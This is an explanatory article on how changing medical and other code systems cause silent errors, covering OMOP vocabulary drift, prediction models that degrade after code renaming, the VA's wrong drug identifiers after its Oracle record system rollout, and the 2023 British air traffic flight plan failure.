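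The change for ICD-10-CM code R53.1, weakness, looks more like a loss. Weakness is one of the symptoms in a definition for transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The code's standard concept moved from conditions to observations, so a search of the conditions table no longer finds it, although the concept is still on the list. The code appears 166.5 million times.

Changes to exclusions are harder to classify. One definition of major surgery selects knee operations but excludes diagnostic procedures. The concept for diagnostic procedures is no longer standard, so unless somebody rewrites the exclusion, it may have no effect, and the definition could select patients who had only a diagnostic procedure.

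Dymshyts and colleagues did not separate the 854 dropped codes into losses and corrections, where the code never belonged in the value set. Most of the codes dropped out because a crosswalk entry changed. The library did not record which vocabulary version each definition was written for, so the team had to infer it from the date the definition was created.

They also did not count patients. A patient drops out of a group only if every code that qualified them is removed. Someone with diabetes may have dozens of visits under several diabetes codes, so removing one code might make no difference, while a patient with a single visit could drop out. The 57% is therefore the share of definitions that need checking, and the share that selected noticeably different patients could be much smaller.

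### What happened to disease rates

In *How do changes in vocabulary mapping and database release versions affect cohort composition*, Hardin, Burrows and colleagues (2025) ran 437 cohort definitions on 13 databases, using vocabularies from February 2024 and February 2025, and compared incidence rates (how often new cases appeared). Of the 5,681 combinations of definition and database, 1,462 had no cases with either vocabulary. Among the other 4,219, the rate changed by 5% or less in 3,983 (94%) and by more than half in only 15.

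Heavy menstrual bleeding was again among the definitions that changed most in one American and one British database. Both databases record their original data in SNOMED CT, and Hardin and colleagues attribute the change to concepts moving within its hierarchy. Using original codes avoids translation errors, but a rule that relies on a hierarchy can still change when the hierarchy's maintainers rearrange it. In a Japanese database, the biggest change was for epoprostenol, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, because the database's owners had filled in missing drug translations.

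These results are reassuring for most research, but the databases were also updated between the two runs, so the vocabulary did not cause every difference. Errors can also cancel out in a rate, as they could at the ICD-10 changeover, so a definition can produce a stable rate and still select different patients.

### Pinning a version

The usual way to stop drift is to pin the vocabulary, or fix the editions that a rule uses. HL7 compares three places to record those editions. An author can write the edition into the value set, but then each new edition of SNOMED CT requires a new version of every value set based on it and every rule that refers to those value sets. Writing the edition into the rule creates similar work, since authors must issue new versions of rules whose meaning has not changed.

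HL7 recommends recording the versions in a separate file, called a manifest, that accompanies a release. When a measure refers to a value set for mammography without giving a version, the software uses the version listed in the manifest, which is dated May 5, 2020. Everyone using the same manifest gets the same codes, even years later. To update the codes, the publisher issues a new manifest without changing the rules.

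Medicare's quality measures already work similarly. Each annual update has its own expansion profile, such as "eCQM Update 2025-05-08", which fixes the vocabulary editions and keeps retired codes that the definitions include. HL7's *Value Set Packages* describes the same approach for US Core, a set of basic requirements for exchanging American health data. US Core 6.1.0 came out with 2023 vocabulary editions, and a 2025 refresh moves the same version to newer ones. HL7 dates version 2.0.0 of its manifest guide to May 2026, and the manifest specification is still labeled for trial use.

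A rule pinned to one version gives reproducible results, but it cannot match codes added after that version. Kostka encountered this problem in early 2021 while trying to study the new Johnson & Johnson COVID vaccine. A database with an older vocabulary might have converted the vaccine's code to 0, meaning "no matching concept", so a search for the vaccine there would have found nobody, even if the hospital had vaccinated thousands of people.

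The data also has to use the pinned release. If a researcher updates a definition but the hospital converted its records with an older release, the definition and the records may use different concepts for the same disease. Updating the records means running the whole conversion again, which is slow for a large database, so even databases within a single organization can use different releases.

OHDSI has since made this easier to manage. Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* that versioning was among the most common problems in a 2023 survey with 183 responses. OHDSI now releases the vocabularies every February and August, with advance notice of changes. Since August 2024, users have been able to download older versions and compare any two. But OHDSI still tells its members to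 use the most recent version, so a researcher repeating an old study has to know which version it used.

Staying on an old version also makes the eventual update larger. *Methods for Managing Vocabulary Evolution in a Multi-Site Centralized Data Repository* (Roddy, Soto and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on newborns that had used the January 2023 vocabulary for all its data. By 2025 the original vocabularies had gained so many codes that the team had to move to the February 2025 version. The project's data included more than 85 million records for about 26,000 patients. Translations to 680 concepts in the standard vocabularies had become invalid, which affected 0.18% of the records but 62% of the patients.

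The project's own additions caused more work. Its staff had created custom concepts for local codes that the standard vocabularies lacked, and 182 of these pointed to concepts that were no longer valid. They accounted for 3.2% of the records. No outside publisher maintains these translations, so the project has to update them itself.

Software found replacements for 782 of the 862 invalid translations by following the links from each retired concept to its successor. People had to resolve the other 80 and review 567 concepts that had changed domain.

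## Prediction models that depend on one system's codes, 2019 to 2025

An analyst can open a stored definition and read which codes it uses. A trained prediction model is harder to check because nobody wrote its rule down. Training software uses data from thousands of past patients to weight each input by how well it helps predict an outcome such as death. If the inputs are codes, each weight applies only to its own code, so a model can have a large weight for item 211 and none for item 220045, even if both stand for heart rate.

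### How a renamed measurement becomes missing data

Most patients never have most tests, so developers build models that can handle missing results, often by filling in a substitute value. If a hospital renames a measurement, the old code stops arriving, and the model treats the test as if nobody had ordered it, fills the gap, and returns a score as usual.

Take a hypothetical model that predicts death from heart rate alone. With *x* as the number of standard deviations above the average heart rate, it calculates:

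log-odds of death = −3 + 1.2*x*

A patient two standard deviations above average has log-odds of −0.6, which is a 35% risk. If heart rate arrives under a new code and the software replaces the missing value with the average, *x* is 0 and the log-odds are −3, which is a 5% risk. Every other patient also gets 5%, so the model no longer distinguishes patients at high risk from those at low risk. This is a silent failure because 5% is a believable risk.

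Real models have many inputs, and losing one usually does less damage. But a new record system can rename them all at once.

### The Boston intensive care units in 2008

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units in 2008. The item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and the other measurements also got new numbers. The hospital's records make up MIMIC-III, a public database that many researchers use to develop prediction models. To protect privacy, MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, so its users normally cannot train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones.

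Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the real years under a special agreement. They studied 21,877 intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012, each the patient's first and at least 36 hours long. Their models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether the patient would die in the unit (7.4% did) and whether the stay would exceed three days (47% did).

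They prepared the same data in four ways:

- **Item numbers:** 181 laboratory tests and vital signs, each under its original number.
- **Principal components:** 68 statistical combinations of those items, which summarize how they vary together.
- **Automatic groups:** software matched the items' written descriptions to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical thesaurus.
- **Expert groups:** people with clinical knowledge sorted the 181 items into 68 concepts, converted each concept to common units and averaged the values.

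The expert groups combined items 211 and 220045, and also merged glucose measurements from finger sticks, serum and whole blood. A rule about finger-stick tests could not use the merged glucose group, but a model that predicts death may lose little accuracy.

The team tested four types of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest averages many decision trees. The other two, LSTM and GRU-D, are neural networks for sequential data, and GRU-D is designed for data with gaps.

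They also compared three training schedules: training a model on 2001 and 2002 data and never updating it, retraining it every year on the previous year's patients, and retraining it every year on all earlier patients. For comparison, they shuffled all the years together, as most MIMIC studies do.

The table shows how well the models predicted death, measured by AUROC, when they were retrained every year on all earlier patients. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each drop is from the 2003 score to the lowest score in any later year.

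| Model | Average AUROC, item numbers | Average AUROC, expert groups | Largest drop, item numbers | Largest drop, expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The largest drop, 0.29, would lower a good score of 0.85 to 0.56, which is little better than guessing. Expert grouping cut that drop to 0.06. It also cut the random forest's drop from 0.10 to 0.03 for long stays, which were harder to predict in every year.

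Yearly retraining did not prevent the drop, and most models that used item numbers were slow to recover. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of data from the new system, and Nestor and colleagues suggest that its handling of gaps in the data helped. The slow recovery is less surprising because stays under the old numbers dominated the training data for years.

The automatic methods helped much less than the experts did. Principal components did worse than plain item numbers. The method relies on items varying together, and items 211 and 220045 could not, because each record system used only one of them. Grouping items by description helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM still did not recover. This method depends on the wording of each description, and it can put one item under several concepts. The experts could also correct for differences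 in units. The study did not test which of these differences between the expert and automatic methods mattered most.

Shuffling the years hid much of the problem. The random forest with item numbers scored 0.82 on shuffled data but averaged 0.76 when tested on future years. With expert groups, it scored 0.86 and 0.85. Shuffling puts patients from both record systems into the training data, so the model learns weights for both sets of numbers before the test. A hospital that relied on such a test would have no warning that a new record system could make the model less accurate. Counting the patients with a value for each input would be a better safeguard, since the count for item 211 would have fallen to zero when the record system changed.

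This result is now dated because it relies on old records and on models that are simple by current standards. The experts' groupings also fit only this database, so another hospital would need its own experts. Later researchers have tried to automate the grouping.

### Learning a mapping from 100 patients

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AutoMap*, considered a small hospital that wants to use a model trained elsewhere. The hospital's codes differ from the model's, it cannot see the original training data, and it has recorded outcomes for only 100 patients.

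AutoMap first turns each of the hospital's codes into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated from which codes appear together in patients' records. Codes that appear alongside similar codes get similar lists. The method relies on the assumption that these similarities form roughly the same pattern in any vocabulary. If heart failure is close to high blood pressure and far from broken bones in ICD-9, the same should hold in ICD-10. The software can therefore rotate one vocabulary's embeddings until their pattern lines up with that of the other vocabulary's embeddings.

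AutoMap matches broad categories before individual codes. For example, ICD-9 code 438.11, for language loss as a late effect of a stroke or similar disease, corresponds to five ICD-10 codes. AutoMap can match it first to diseases of the circulation, then to diseases of the brain's blood vessels, and then to the five codes. Finally, it uses data from the 100 patients to adjust the mapping so that the original model predicts their outcomes better.

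The table shows how well one type of neural network predicted death, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives a score equal to the share of patients who died. That share differs between databases, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows that use different databases.

| What changed | New model trained on 100 patients | Existing model moved with AutoMap | New model trained on all the target data |
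|---|---|---|---|
| ICD edition only | 0.174 | 0.271 | 0.265 |
| ICD edition and region (Midwest to South) | 0.143 | 0.199 | 0.258 |
| Diagnosis codes to drug codes, one hospital | 0.470 | 0.590 | 0.715 |

In the first test, the team split patients from the same hospitals at random, so little except the codes differed. The transferred model did about as well as one trained on all the target data. When the hospitals changed too, it scored 23% lower than the fully trained model. This suggests that differences between hospitals reduced performance more than differences between codes. But AutoMap builds its embeddings from local records, so different practices in the South could also have made the mapping worse.

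Predicting length of stay in the South was even harder. Training a new model on 100 southern patients worked slightly better than transferring any model from the Midwest. Wu and colleagues suggest that hospitals have different rules about how long patients stay in intensive care, in which case even a perfect crosswalk would not have solved the problem.

When AutoMap mapped codes between ICD editions, the correct code was among the ten closest candidates only 67% of the time, yet the predictions remained accurate. A model can still predict well despite such errors because a neighboring code often implies a similar risk. A rule that acts on one particular diagnosis needs the correct code, so a mapping that is good enough for prediction may be too inaccurate for rules.

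The tests with 100 patients also did not compare AutoMap with an ordinary crosswalk, so they do not show that a hospital moving between ICD editions needs AutoMap. It is more clearly useful for local codes that have no crosswalk.

### A British heart failure model in Boston

In *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) chained existing crosswalks together to move a model called TRisk from Britain to the United States. TRisk uses a heart failure patient's past diagnoses, drugs and procedures to predict death within 36 months.

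The team identified 403,534 patients through English general practices and kept a quarter of the practices for testing. In the test practices, TRisk reached a C-index of 0.845, compared with 0.728 for an established heart failure score adapted to the same records. The C-index resembles AUROC but also takes into account how soon patients died.

The American data covered 21,767 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital in the 2019 study. TRisk accepts only the codes it was trained on, so the team had to translate the codes in the American records.

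| Records | American codes | Intermediate step | Codes that TRisk accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | ICD-9 and ICD-10 | None | ICD-10 |
| Drugs | National Drug Codes | None | British formulary sections or ingredient codes |
| Procedures | ICD-9 and ICD-10 procedure codes | SNOMED CT | OPCS-4, a British procedure vocabulary |

The formulary sections are broad groups of drugs, so TRisk already had some of the protection that grouping gives.

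The team then fine-tuned TRisk by continuing its training on 8,707 of the American patients. On the other 13,060, it reached a C-index of 0.802. Without fine-tuning, the C-index was about 0.04 lower, and a version trained only on the American patients did no better than guessing. Training on the British data was therefore still useful after the codes were translated.

The risk estimates transferred less well than the ranking of patients. Without fine-tuning, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 31 percentage points at 12 months and 17 at 36 months. Fine-tuning reduced both to about 5. The model without fine-tuning underestimated the higher risks, so a hospital that reviewed every patient with a predicted risk above 50% would have missed some who needed attention.

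Diagnoses lost when codes are translated could cause such underestimates, as the missing heart rate did in the hypothetical model. But the American patients came from hospital admissions and the British ones from general practices, so the Americans may have been sicker. Fine-tuning corrects for both, so it can't be used to tell which was responsible.

### Shared representations in the United States and France

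Crosswalks cover only codes somebody has already mapped. In *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data*, Zhou, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected 50,738 distinct codes from six American health systems and Bordeaux University Hospital. About 69% lay outside the standard vocabularies and groupings the team used. The share was 78% in Bordeaux, partly because France has its own procedure codes, and zero at two of the American systems.

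GAME gives hospitals' standard and local codes embeddings in a single shared space. Each hospital contributes counts of which codes occur within 30 days of each other, so no patient records leave the hospital. Standard codes that several hospitals use serve as fixed points for placing the local ones. GAME also uses published links between medical concepts and a language model's output on which codes match.

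The team tested GAME on local laboratory codes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which experts had already mapped to LOINC. Its first choice was correct for 74.2% of the codes, compared with at most 62.2% for the other methods. The correct answer was among its first ten choices for 90.7% of them. GAME could therefore save a human mapper a lot of searching, but software that always accepted the first choice would mistranslate about a quarter of the codes.

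The French evidence is more limited. For 537 pairs of Bordeaux procedure codes and American procedure categories, GAME's similarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human judgments. GAME tended to score better matches higher, but the correlation does not show how often its first choice was right. The team did not transfer any patient-level prediction between France and the United States.

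The models in this table predict a suicide attempt within a year among patients with mental health disorders. All were developed at Mass General Brigham in Boston, and the team then applied them at Duke University in North Carolina.

| Model | AUROC in Boston | AUROC at Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.670 | 0.630 |
| Existing clinical risk model | 0.724 | 0.645 |
| Demographics and selected original codes | 0.737 | 0.670 |
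| Demographics and GAME embeddings | 0.684 | 0.689 |

The GAME model's performance did not drop when it was moved to Duke, where it nearly matched the best locally trained model, which scored 0.693. In Boston, however, the model with the original codes was clearly better. Shared embeddings seem to lose local detail to gain portability, much as detail is lost when expert groups merge different glucose tests. A hospital that trains a model on its own records may do better with its own codes until those codes change.

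### Changed codes or changed care

These studies show that a model can lose accuracy when it moves to a new system, but few measure how much of the loss is due to codes. The Boston study of 2019 comes closest, because it tested item numbers and expert groups on the same patients in the same years. The random forest's drop was 0.29 with item numbers and 0.06 with expert groups, so the renaming probably caused most of the original drop. The 0.23 difference is only approximate, because grouping also left fewer gaps in the data. The remaining 0.06 could come from imperfect groups or from changes in care. In 2004, for example, four years before the new system arrived, staff suddenly began recording one blood pressure measurement much more often.

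Codes can also affect the outcome a model predicts. Zhou and colleagues used GAME to sort Alzheimer's patients at three American systems into groups with faster and slower decline. In the faster group, the median time to nursing home admission was 37 months in Pittsburgh and 94 months at Duke. The team identified admissions by diagnosis codes for entering a residential facility. Duke's patients may have stayed at home longer, or its staff may have used those codes less often.

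*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes gaps in records that arise when wards adopt software at different times, a bug interrupts recording, or a hospital drops a measurement to reduce nurses' workload. Gaps can also appear during a move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 if hospitals have no legal duty to code diagnoses for a year. The guide recommends documenting such changes when extracting the data, since researchers may not be able to work them out later.

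In *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records*, Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to restore diagnosis codes that are probably missing, such as those another provider never shared. Restoring these codes improved later predictions. However, a restored code is a prediction, and a rule that treats it as a doctor's diagnosis could act on a disease the patient does not have.

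*An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data* (2025) found that only half of the ICD-9 procedure codes in one large health system shared a mapping with an ICD-10 code, and it warns that models could perform worse as a result. The effect on a model depends on both how many codes are unmatched and how much weight the model gives them.

A more direct test would be to translate the British patients' records into American codes and back, and then run TRisk on them again, so that only the codes differed.

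## Wrong drug identifiers in veterans' records, 2020 to 2025

Errors can also occur when codes pass between systems that share a vocabulary. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives each drug a single number that all its hospitals use, so the hospitals should not need a crosswalk to share prescriptions. But from October 2020 to April 2023, a software error attached the wrong numbers to some prescriptions sent from one record system to another.

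The department was replacing its old record system, VistA, with a commercial one from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched on October 24, 2020, and four more sites in Washington, Ohio and Oregon followed in 2022. Another 166 medical centers stayed on VistA. Veterans can use any of these hospitals, so the two systems had to share medication records.

### How the identifiers went wrong

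The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes how the new system and VistA were meant to share drug data. When a doctor at a site using the new system prescribes a drug, the system sends the drug's identifier to the Health Data Repository, a central database of veterans' medications and allergies. If a doctor at a VistA hospital later orders another drug for the same patient, VistA retrieves the stored identifiers, checks the new order against them, and warns the doctor about any interactions, allergies or duplicate prescriptions.

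The department's documentation calls the identifier a "meaningless number", which fits Cimino's advice that codes should carry no information in their digits. But nobody can tell from the number alone that it belongs to a different drug. VistA ran its checks on the wrong drug, whereas a British air traffic system shut down in 2023 over an ambiguous identifier.

The error affected prescriptions filled by the department's mail-order pharmacies, which handle about 80% of its outpatient prescriptions. When a pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together before shipping, the instructions for building the message to the repository gave different drugs the same identifier. Only the repository's copy was wrong; patients still received the right drugs, and the new system's own records were correct.

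Suppose a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin, but the repository lists it under the identifier for sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction.

| Drug ordered at a VistA hospital | Correct response | Response with the wrong identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding when combined with warfarin | Interaction warning | No warning |
| Nitroglycerin, which can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure when combined with sildenafil | No warning | False warning |
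| Warfarin | Duplicate warning | No warning |

The two missing warnings are silent failures, but the department discovered the error because of a false warning. On March 31, 2023, a doctor at a VistA hospital prescribed a drug for a patient who had earlier received care at a new-system site. VistA warned of an interaction with one of the patient's existing drugs, but staff knew the two drugs did not interact. The same day, specialists traced the problem to the identifiers. By then the new system had been sending wrong identifiers for more than 29 months.

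### Testing from one end to the other

The department's modernization office had written a test plan for the connection, and Oracle had carried it out. Case (2024) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that the tests had focused on sending data from the new system to the repository. Nobody had checked whether the data was accurate when doctors at VistA hospitals used it.

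The transmission test missed an error that arose in transmission, possibly because the testers checked that messages arrived in the right format but did not compare each identifier with the drug prescribed. Another possible reason is that they sent prescriptions one at a time, which would never have triggered the error. The Inspector General did not establish whether either happened.

At the February 2024 hearing, Case called for end-to-end testing (transcript in House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive*, 2025). To test this connection, a tester could prescribe two drugs at a new-system site and have the mail-order pharmacy process them together. The tester would then use VistA to order a third drug that interacts with only one of the two. The test would pass only if VistA warned of an interaction with that drug and not with the other.

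Mike Sicilia, an Oracle executive, told the hearing he was not sure why the original tests had missed the error. He did not think the testing process was fundamentally flawed, but said it relied too much on manual checks and that the companies and the department should automate more of it.

End-to-end tests could also have caught other faults that the department found while investigating the identifiers. In June 2023 it warned its hospitals that the repository could have missing, duplicate or incorrect information about medications and allergies. For example, VistA could show a drug as current after a doctor at a site using the new system had stopped it.

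At least part of this second problem came from the design of the connection. The document that defined the messages covered dispensing drugs but not later events, such as a doctor stopping a prescription, so software that followed it perfectly would still have left VistA with an outdated list. Stopping a prescription in one system and checking for the change in the other would have revealed the omission, but testing the software against the document could not have.

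### Repairing the software but not the records

Oracle corrected the software on April 7, 2023, a week after the discovery. Prescriptions processed from then on had the right identifiers, but the correction did not change the wrong ones already in the repository, so VistA hospitals continued to run safety checks on wrong data.

The department asked Oracle to send corrected data, but its pharmacy council withdrew the request in November 2023. Most of the department's prescriptions expire after a year, so the council expected the last of the affected ones to expire by April 7, 2024. Robert Silverman, who chaired the council, told the hearing that no process existed for resending the data or correcting it in the repository. He estimated that building one would take about six months and divert money and attention from other pharmacy improvements.

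A six-month project that began in November 2023 would have finished after the last affected prescription expired. But if the department had started in April 2023, when it began evaluating the options, the correction could have been ready by about October, so the delay was one reason the case for waiting became stronger.

Prescriptions also did not automatically drop out of the safety checks when they expired. In November 2023 the department began running a program that marked affected records inactive once they were 485 days old, about four months after a one-year prescription expires. The department planned to keep running it until August 2024, and told the Inspector General that doctors at VistA hospitals needed to remain vigilant until then. Marking a record inactive can prevent a false warning, but does not restore warnings about the drug the patient was actually taking.

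Oracle gave a different account. Sicilia said the company had delivered 10 data files to the repository between May and November 2023, and that these corrected the interaction and duplicate checks. Case replied that, as far as his office knew, the problem remained unless someone had fixed it since September. In its written response in March 2024, the department said that mail-order records from before the software correction still had the wrong identifiers, which supports the Inspector General on this point. Oracle may have sent files that addressed other errors, but they evidently did not repair these records.

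The parties also disagreed about who was responsible. The Inspector General attributed the wrong identifiers to an error in Oracle's code. Sicilia said he was "not sure that we broke anything here" and blamed the complexity of connecting several record systems. When a member of Congress asked who should pay to repair the data, Sicilia said Oracle fixed defects in its own system at no charge but that he did not have the details of this case.

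### How many patients were at risk

The Inspector General's report contains two estimates of the number of patients involved, and they measure different things.

| Group | Patients | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Had a prescription or a recorded allergy at a new-system site | About 250,000 | Any of the transmission faults, if they went to a VistA hospital |
| Had uncorrected mail-order data | About 120,000 | Wrong identifiers, if they went to a VistA hospital |
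| Had uncorrected mail-order data and had received prescriptions at a VistA hospital | About 67,000 | Wrong identifiers in a check that may already have taken place |

The larger estimate is broad because the department could not work out whose data the other faults had affected, so it counted everyone who might be at risk as of September 2023. About 190,000 patients had a prescription from a new-system site, 126,000 had an allergy recorded at one, and 68,000 were in both groups. Counting those 68,000 only once gives a total of 248,000.

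In its conclusion, the report describes all 250,000 as having received care at a VistA hospital, but the calculation does not require that. It includes anyone who used only the Spokane hospital, even though that hospital's safety checks used the new system's correct records.

The group of 67,000 is the most useful for judging the effect of the wrong identifiers, because these patients had used both kinds of hospital. But the figure is not a count of faulty checks. A wrong identifier changes a check's result only if the real drug and the listed one would produce different warnings, and many pairs of drugs produce no warning.

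At the hearing, Neil Evans, who led the department's modernization office, said it had found no case of harm from the faulty interaction checks and was still looking. This is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because without a review of affected patients' care, a bleed caused by a missed interaction could easily look like an ordinary side effect. In December 2023, a senior health official had told the Inspector General's staff that they knew of no comprehensive plan for such a review.

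### The patient without prednisone

The Inspector General reported one patient whose care suffered, but because of a missing prescription, not a wrong identifier. The patient had post-traumatic stress disorder and a brain injury that left their body unable to produce enough cortisol, a hormone essential to life. They needed to take the steroid prednisone every day to replace it.

In spring 2023 the patient was due to enter a residential treatment program at a VistA hospital. Four days beforehand, a pharmacist reviewed the patient's medications. A doctor at a new-system site had prescribed prednisone about a month before the admission, but this prescription did not appear in the VistA data the pharmacist used. The data made it look as if the patient had finished taking prednisone at least three months earlier.

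A nurse practitioner reviewed the list again on the day of admission. The patient could not say what some of the drugs were for, and their spouse, who normally helped with medications, had not taken part in the pharmacist's review. The program did not order prednisone.

On the fifth day the patient became withdrawn and angry, felt faint and asked for more prednisone. A nurse replied that it was not on the list. The patient eventually found the prescription on their phone, and an ambulance took them to an emergency room, where they received the drug. They returned to the program that evening.

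VistA also produced a false interaction warning during the admission, which the nurse practitioner overrode. A wrong identifier may have caused the warning, but the Inspector General did not trace it to one. The warning did not cause the patient to go without prednisone. Evans's statement about harm does not contradict this case, because he was referring only to the interaction checks.

### Why manual checks were a weak substitute

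From March 31, 2023, the department told doctors at VistA hospitals to check new prescriptions by hand for any patient who had used a new-system site. They could look up the patient's drugs in a separate viewer that showed records from both systems, then enter them into a drug-interaction database. Evans said the viewer's medication list was accurate and that the database gave him more useful information than the automatic check.

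This could work well for a doctor who knew about the problem and had enough time. But VistA had run the check for every order, and now doctors had to remember which patients needed a manual one. One department official said veterans commonly take 10 to 20 drugs or more, so even entering the list could take a while. Evans confirmed that the manual check was not mandatory.

The department offered hospitals an optional reminder that identified patients from new-system sites. It also reported that every hospital had acknowledged its June 2023 safety notice, but the Inspector General found no process for confirming that frontline staff had received the instructions or were following them.

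Manual review can fail even when the correct information is available. In the prednisone case, two reviews within four days missed the recent prescription, which the separate viewer would have shown.

Patients could have helped if they had known about the problem. In June 2023 a department review team recommended writing to them, and in August it circulated a draft letter asking them to bring their medications to appointments in the original containers. The plan had no deadline and nobody assigned to send the letters, and by late October the Columbus site had taken no action. The Inspector General also objected that the letter did not explain the risk of harm. At the February 2024 hearing, Evans promised that the department would notify the affected veterans.

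### Closed recommendations and new hospitals

The VA Office of Inspector General made nine recommendations in March 2024. The department accepted them all, and the office has since closed each one as implemented. It closed the recommendation to notify patients in November 2024 and the one to correct the repository's data in February 2025. The recommendation to decide whether a review for patient harm was needed, and to carry it out, closed in May 2025. The last two, on pharmacy safety and usability, closed that August. Closure means that the office accepted the department's response, but it does not establish how many faulty checks had occurred or whether they had harmed anyone.

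Meanwhile, the department planned to expand the new system, starting with four sites in Michigan and adding nine more in 2026, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. More patients would then have records in both systems, at least until most hospitals had switched, so accurate transmission between the systems would matter more.

Staff were still reporting problems before the expansion. In December 2025, The Spokesman-Review described a notice from that September in which the department told doctors and pharmacists to stop using a tool for checking doses because "users cannot verify which content is correct". This fault was different from the wrong identifiers, but it also affected an automatic safety check.

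Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reported that 32 of the Inspector General's recommendations about the new system remained open as the department prepared to resume installations in April. In an August letter to the department, Baumgartner (2026), a Republican congressman from Washington State, acknowledged progress but noted that several significant recommendations were still unresolved, including two from an audit of major performance incidents and four from an audit of the project's schedule. The unresolved recommendations are evidence that the project still had problems, but not that the wrong drug identifiers had returned.

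## Flight plans and job titles outside medicine, 2018 to 2025

The wrong drug identifiers in veterans' records went unnoticed for 29 months because the safety checks ran normally on the wrong drug. On August 28, 2023, by contrast, an ambiguous identifier led British air traffic control software to an impossible result. The software detected it and within 20 seconds had stopped processing flight plans. Errors in American disability decisions can go unnoticed, as in the medical cases. These decisions rely on matching two lists of occupations, and the match can produce badly wrong job numbers that look like any others.

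### One flight plan in two formats

An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace files a flight plan. The plan describes the route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions, and airways, which are named routes between them. For European flights, the airline sends the plan to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol's software converts the plan from the international format to a European one called ADEXP, adds waypoints that the airline did not list, and sends the converted plan to each country on the route. In Britain, it goes to NATS, the company that controls most of the country's airspace. A NATS program called FPRSA-R then extracts the British part of the route for the controllers.

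The flight that caused the failure was going from Los Angeles to Paris, and its plan followed all the rules. The airline had described the last stretch across the English Channel with one airway, UN859, between the waypoints GWC and LGL. Eurocontrol's longer list added the points in between, including SITET, where the flight would leave British airspace. The file, which NATS reproduces in its final investigation report, contained both the airline's route and the longer list.

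The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an outside panel wrote for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, explains what FPRSA-R did next. The program found APSOV, the point where the flight entered British airspace. It then took the exit point, SITET, from the longer list and looked for it in the airline's route. SITET was not there, which is normal because an airline does not have to name the exit point. The program was designed to try each subsequent waypoint in the longer list until it found one that was also in the airline's route.

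| Waypoint in the longer list | In the airline's route? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SITET, the true exit point | No | Rejected |
| ETRAT | No | Rejected |
| DVL, Deauville in France | Yes, but there DVL meant Devil's Lake, North Dakota | Accepted |

The two places are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. According to the timings in the file, the flight would pass Devil's Lake almost six hours before it reached Britain, so the program's result had the flight leaving British airspace before entering it.

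Keeping the original code next to its translation is good practice in medicine, and this file had the equivalent. Having both didn't help, because the program matched the two lists by identifier alone. The longer list also gave an expected time for each waypoint, and the times for Devil's Lake and Deauville were seven hours apart. The repair NATS installed in September 2023 uses the order of the route to stop the program from searching for an exit point earlier than the entry point.

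More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another. International standards call for waypoints with the same abbreviation to be far apart, which also makes a mix-up easier to detect, since the resulting route will often be absurd. If the wrong DVL had been beyond Britain on the way to Paris, the entry and exit would have been in a possible order, and FPRSA-R might have sent controllers a wrong route without raising an error.

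NATS stresses that the failure was rare. Six conditions had to coincide, and the program had processed more than 15 million plans without that happening. But NATS had anticipated duplicate waypoints. Its design document described how to handle them, and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when writing the code.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the omission. NATS ran more than 400,000 test plans before accepting a major rewrite of the program in 2021. If a plan like this one occurs once in 15 million flight plans, a random sample of 400,000 has less than a 3% chance of containing one. A tester working from the design document could have written a plan with two waypoints of the same name, one on either side of Britain.

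### Why the backup stopped too

When FPRSA-R reached the impossible route, it raised a critical exception, an error after which a program cannot continue, and disconnected itself so that no corrupt data could reach the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protect against a hardware fault, but they ran the same software.

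Restarting them did not help either, because the message system that feeds FPRSA-R removes a plan from its queue only after FPRSA-R has finished with it. FPRSA-R never finished with this plan, so the message system resent it at each reconnection and FPRSA-R stopped again. The error log did not identify the plan. The failure began at 8:32 a.m., and NATS did not call its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, until 12:39 p.m. The company estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes of the call. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m.

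In the meantime, staff had to type plans in by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, while FPRSA-R handles about 800 in a busy hour. The controllers' system holds four hours of plans in advance, but these become outdated as flights change, so NATS began restricting traffic at 11 a.m. It first allowed 360 flights an hour and had reduced this to 30 by 1 p.m.

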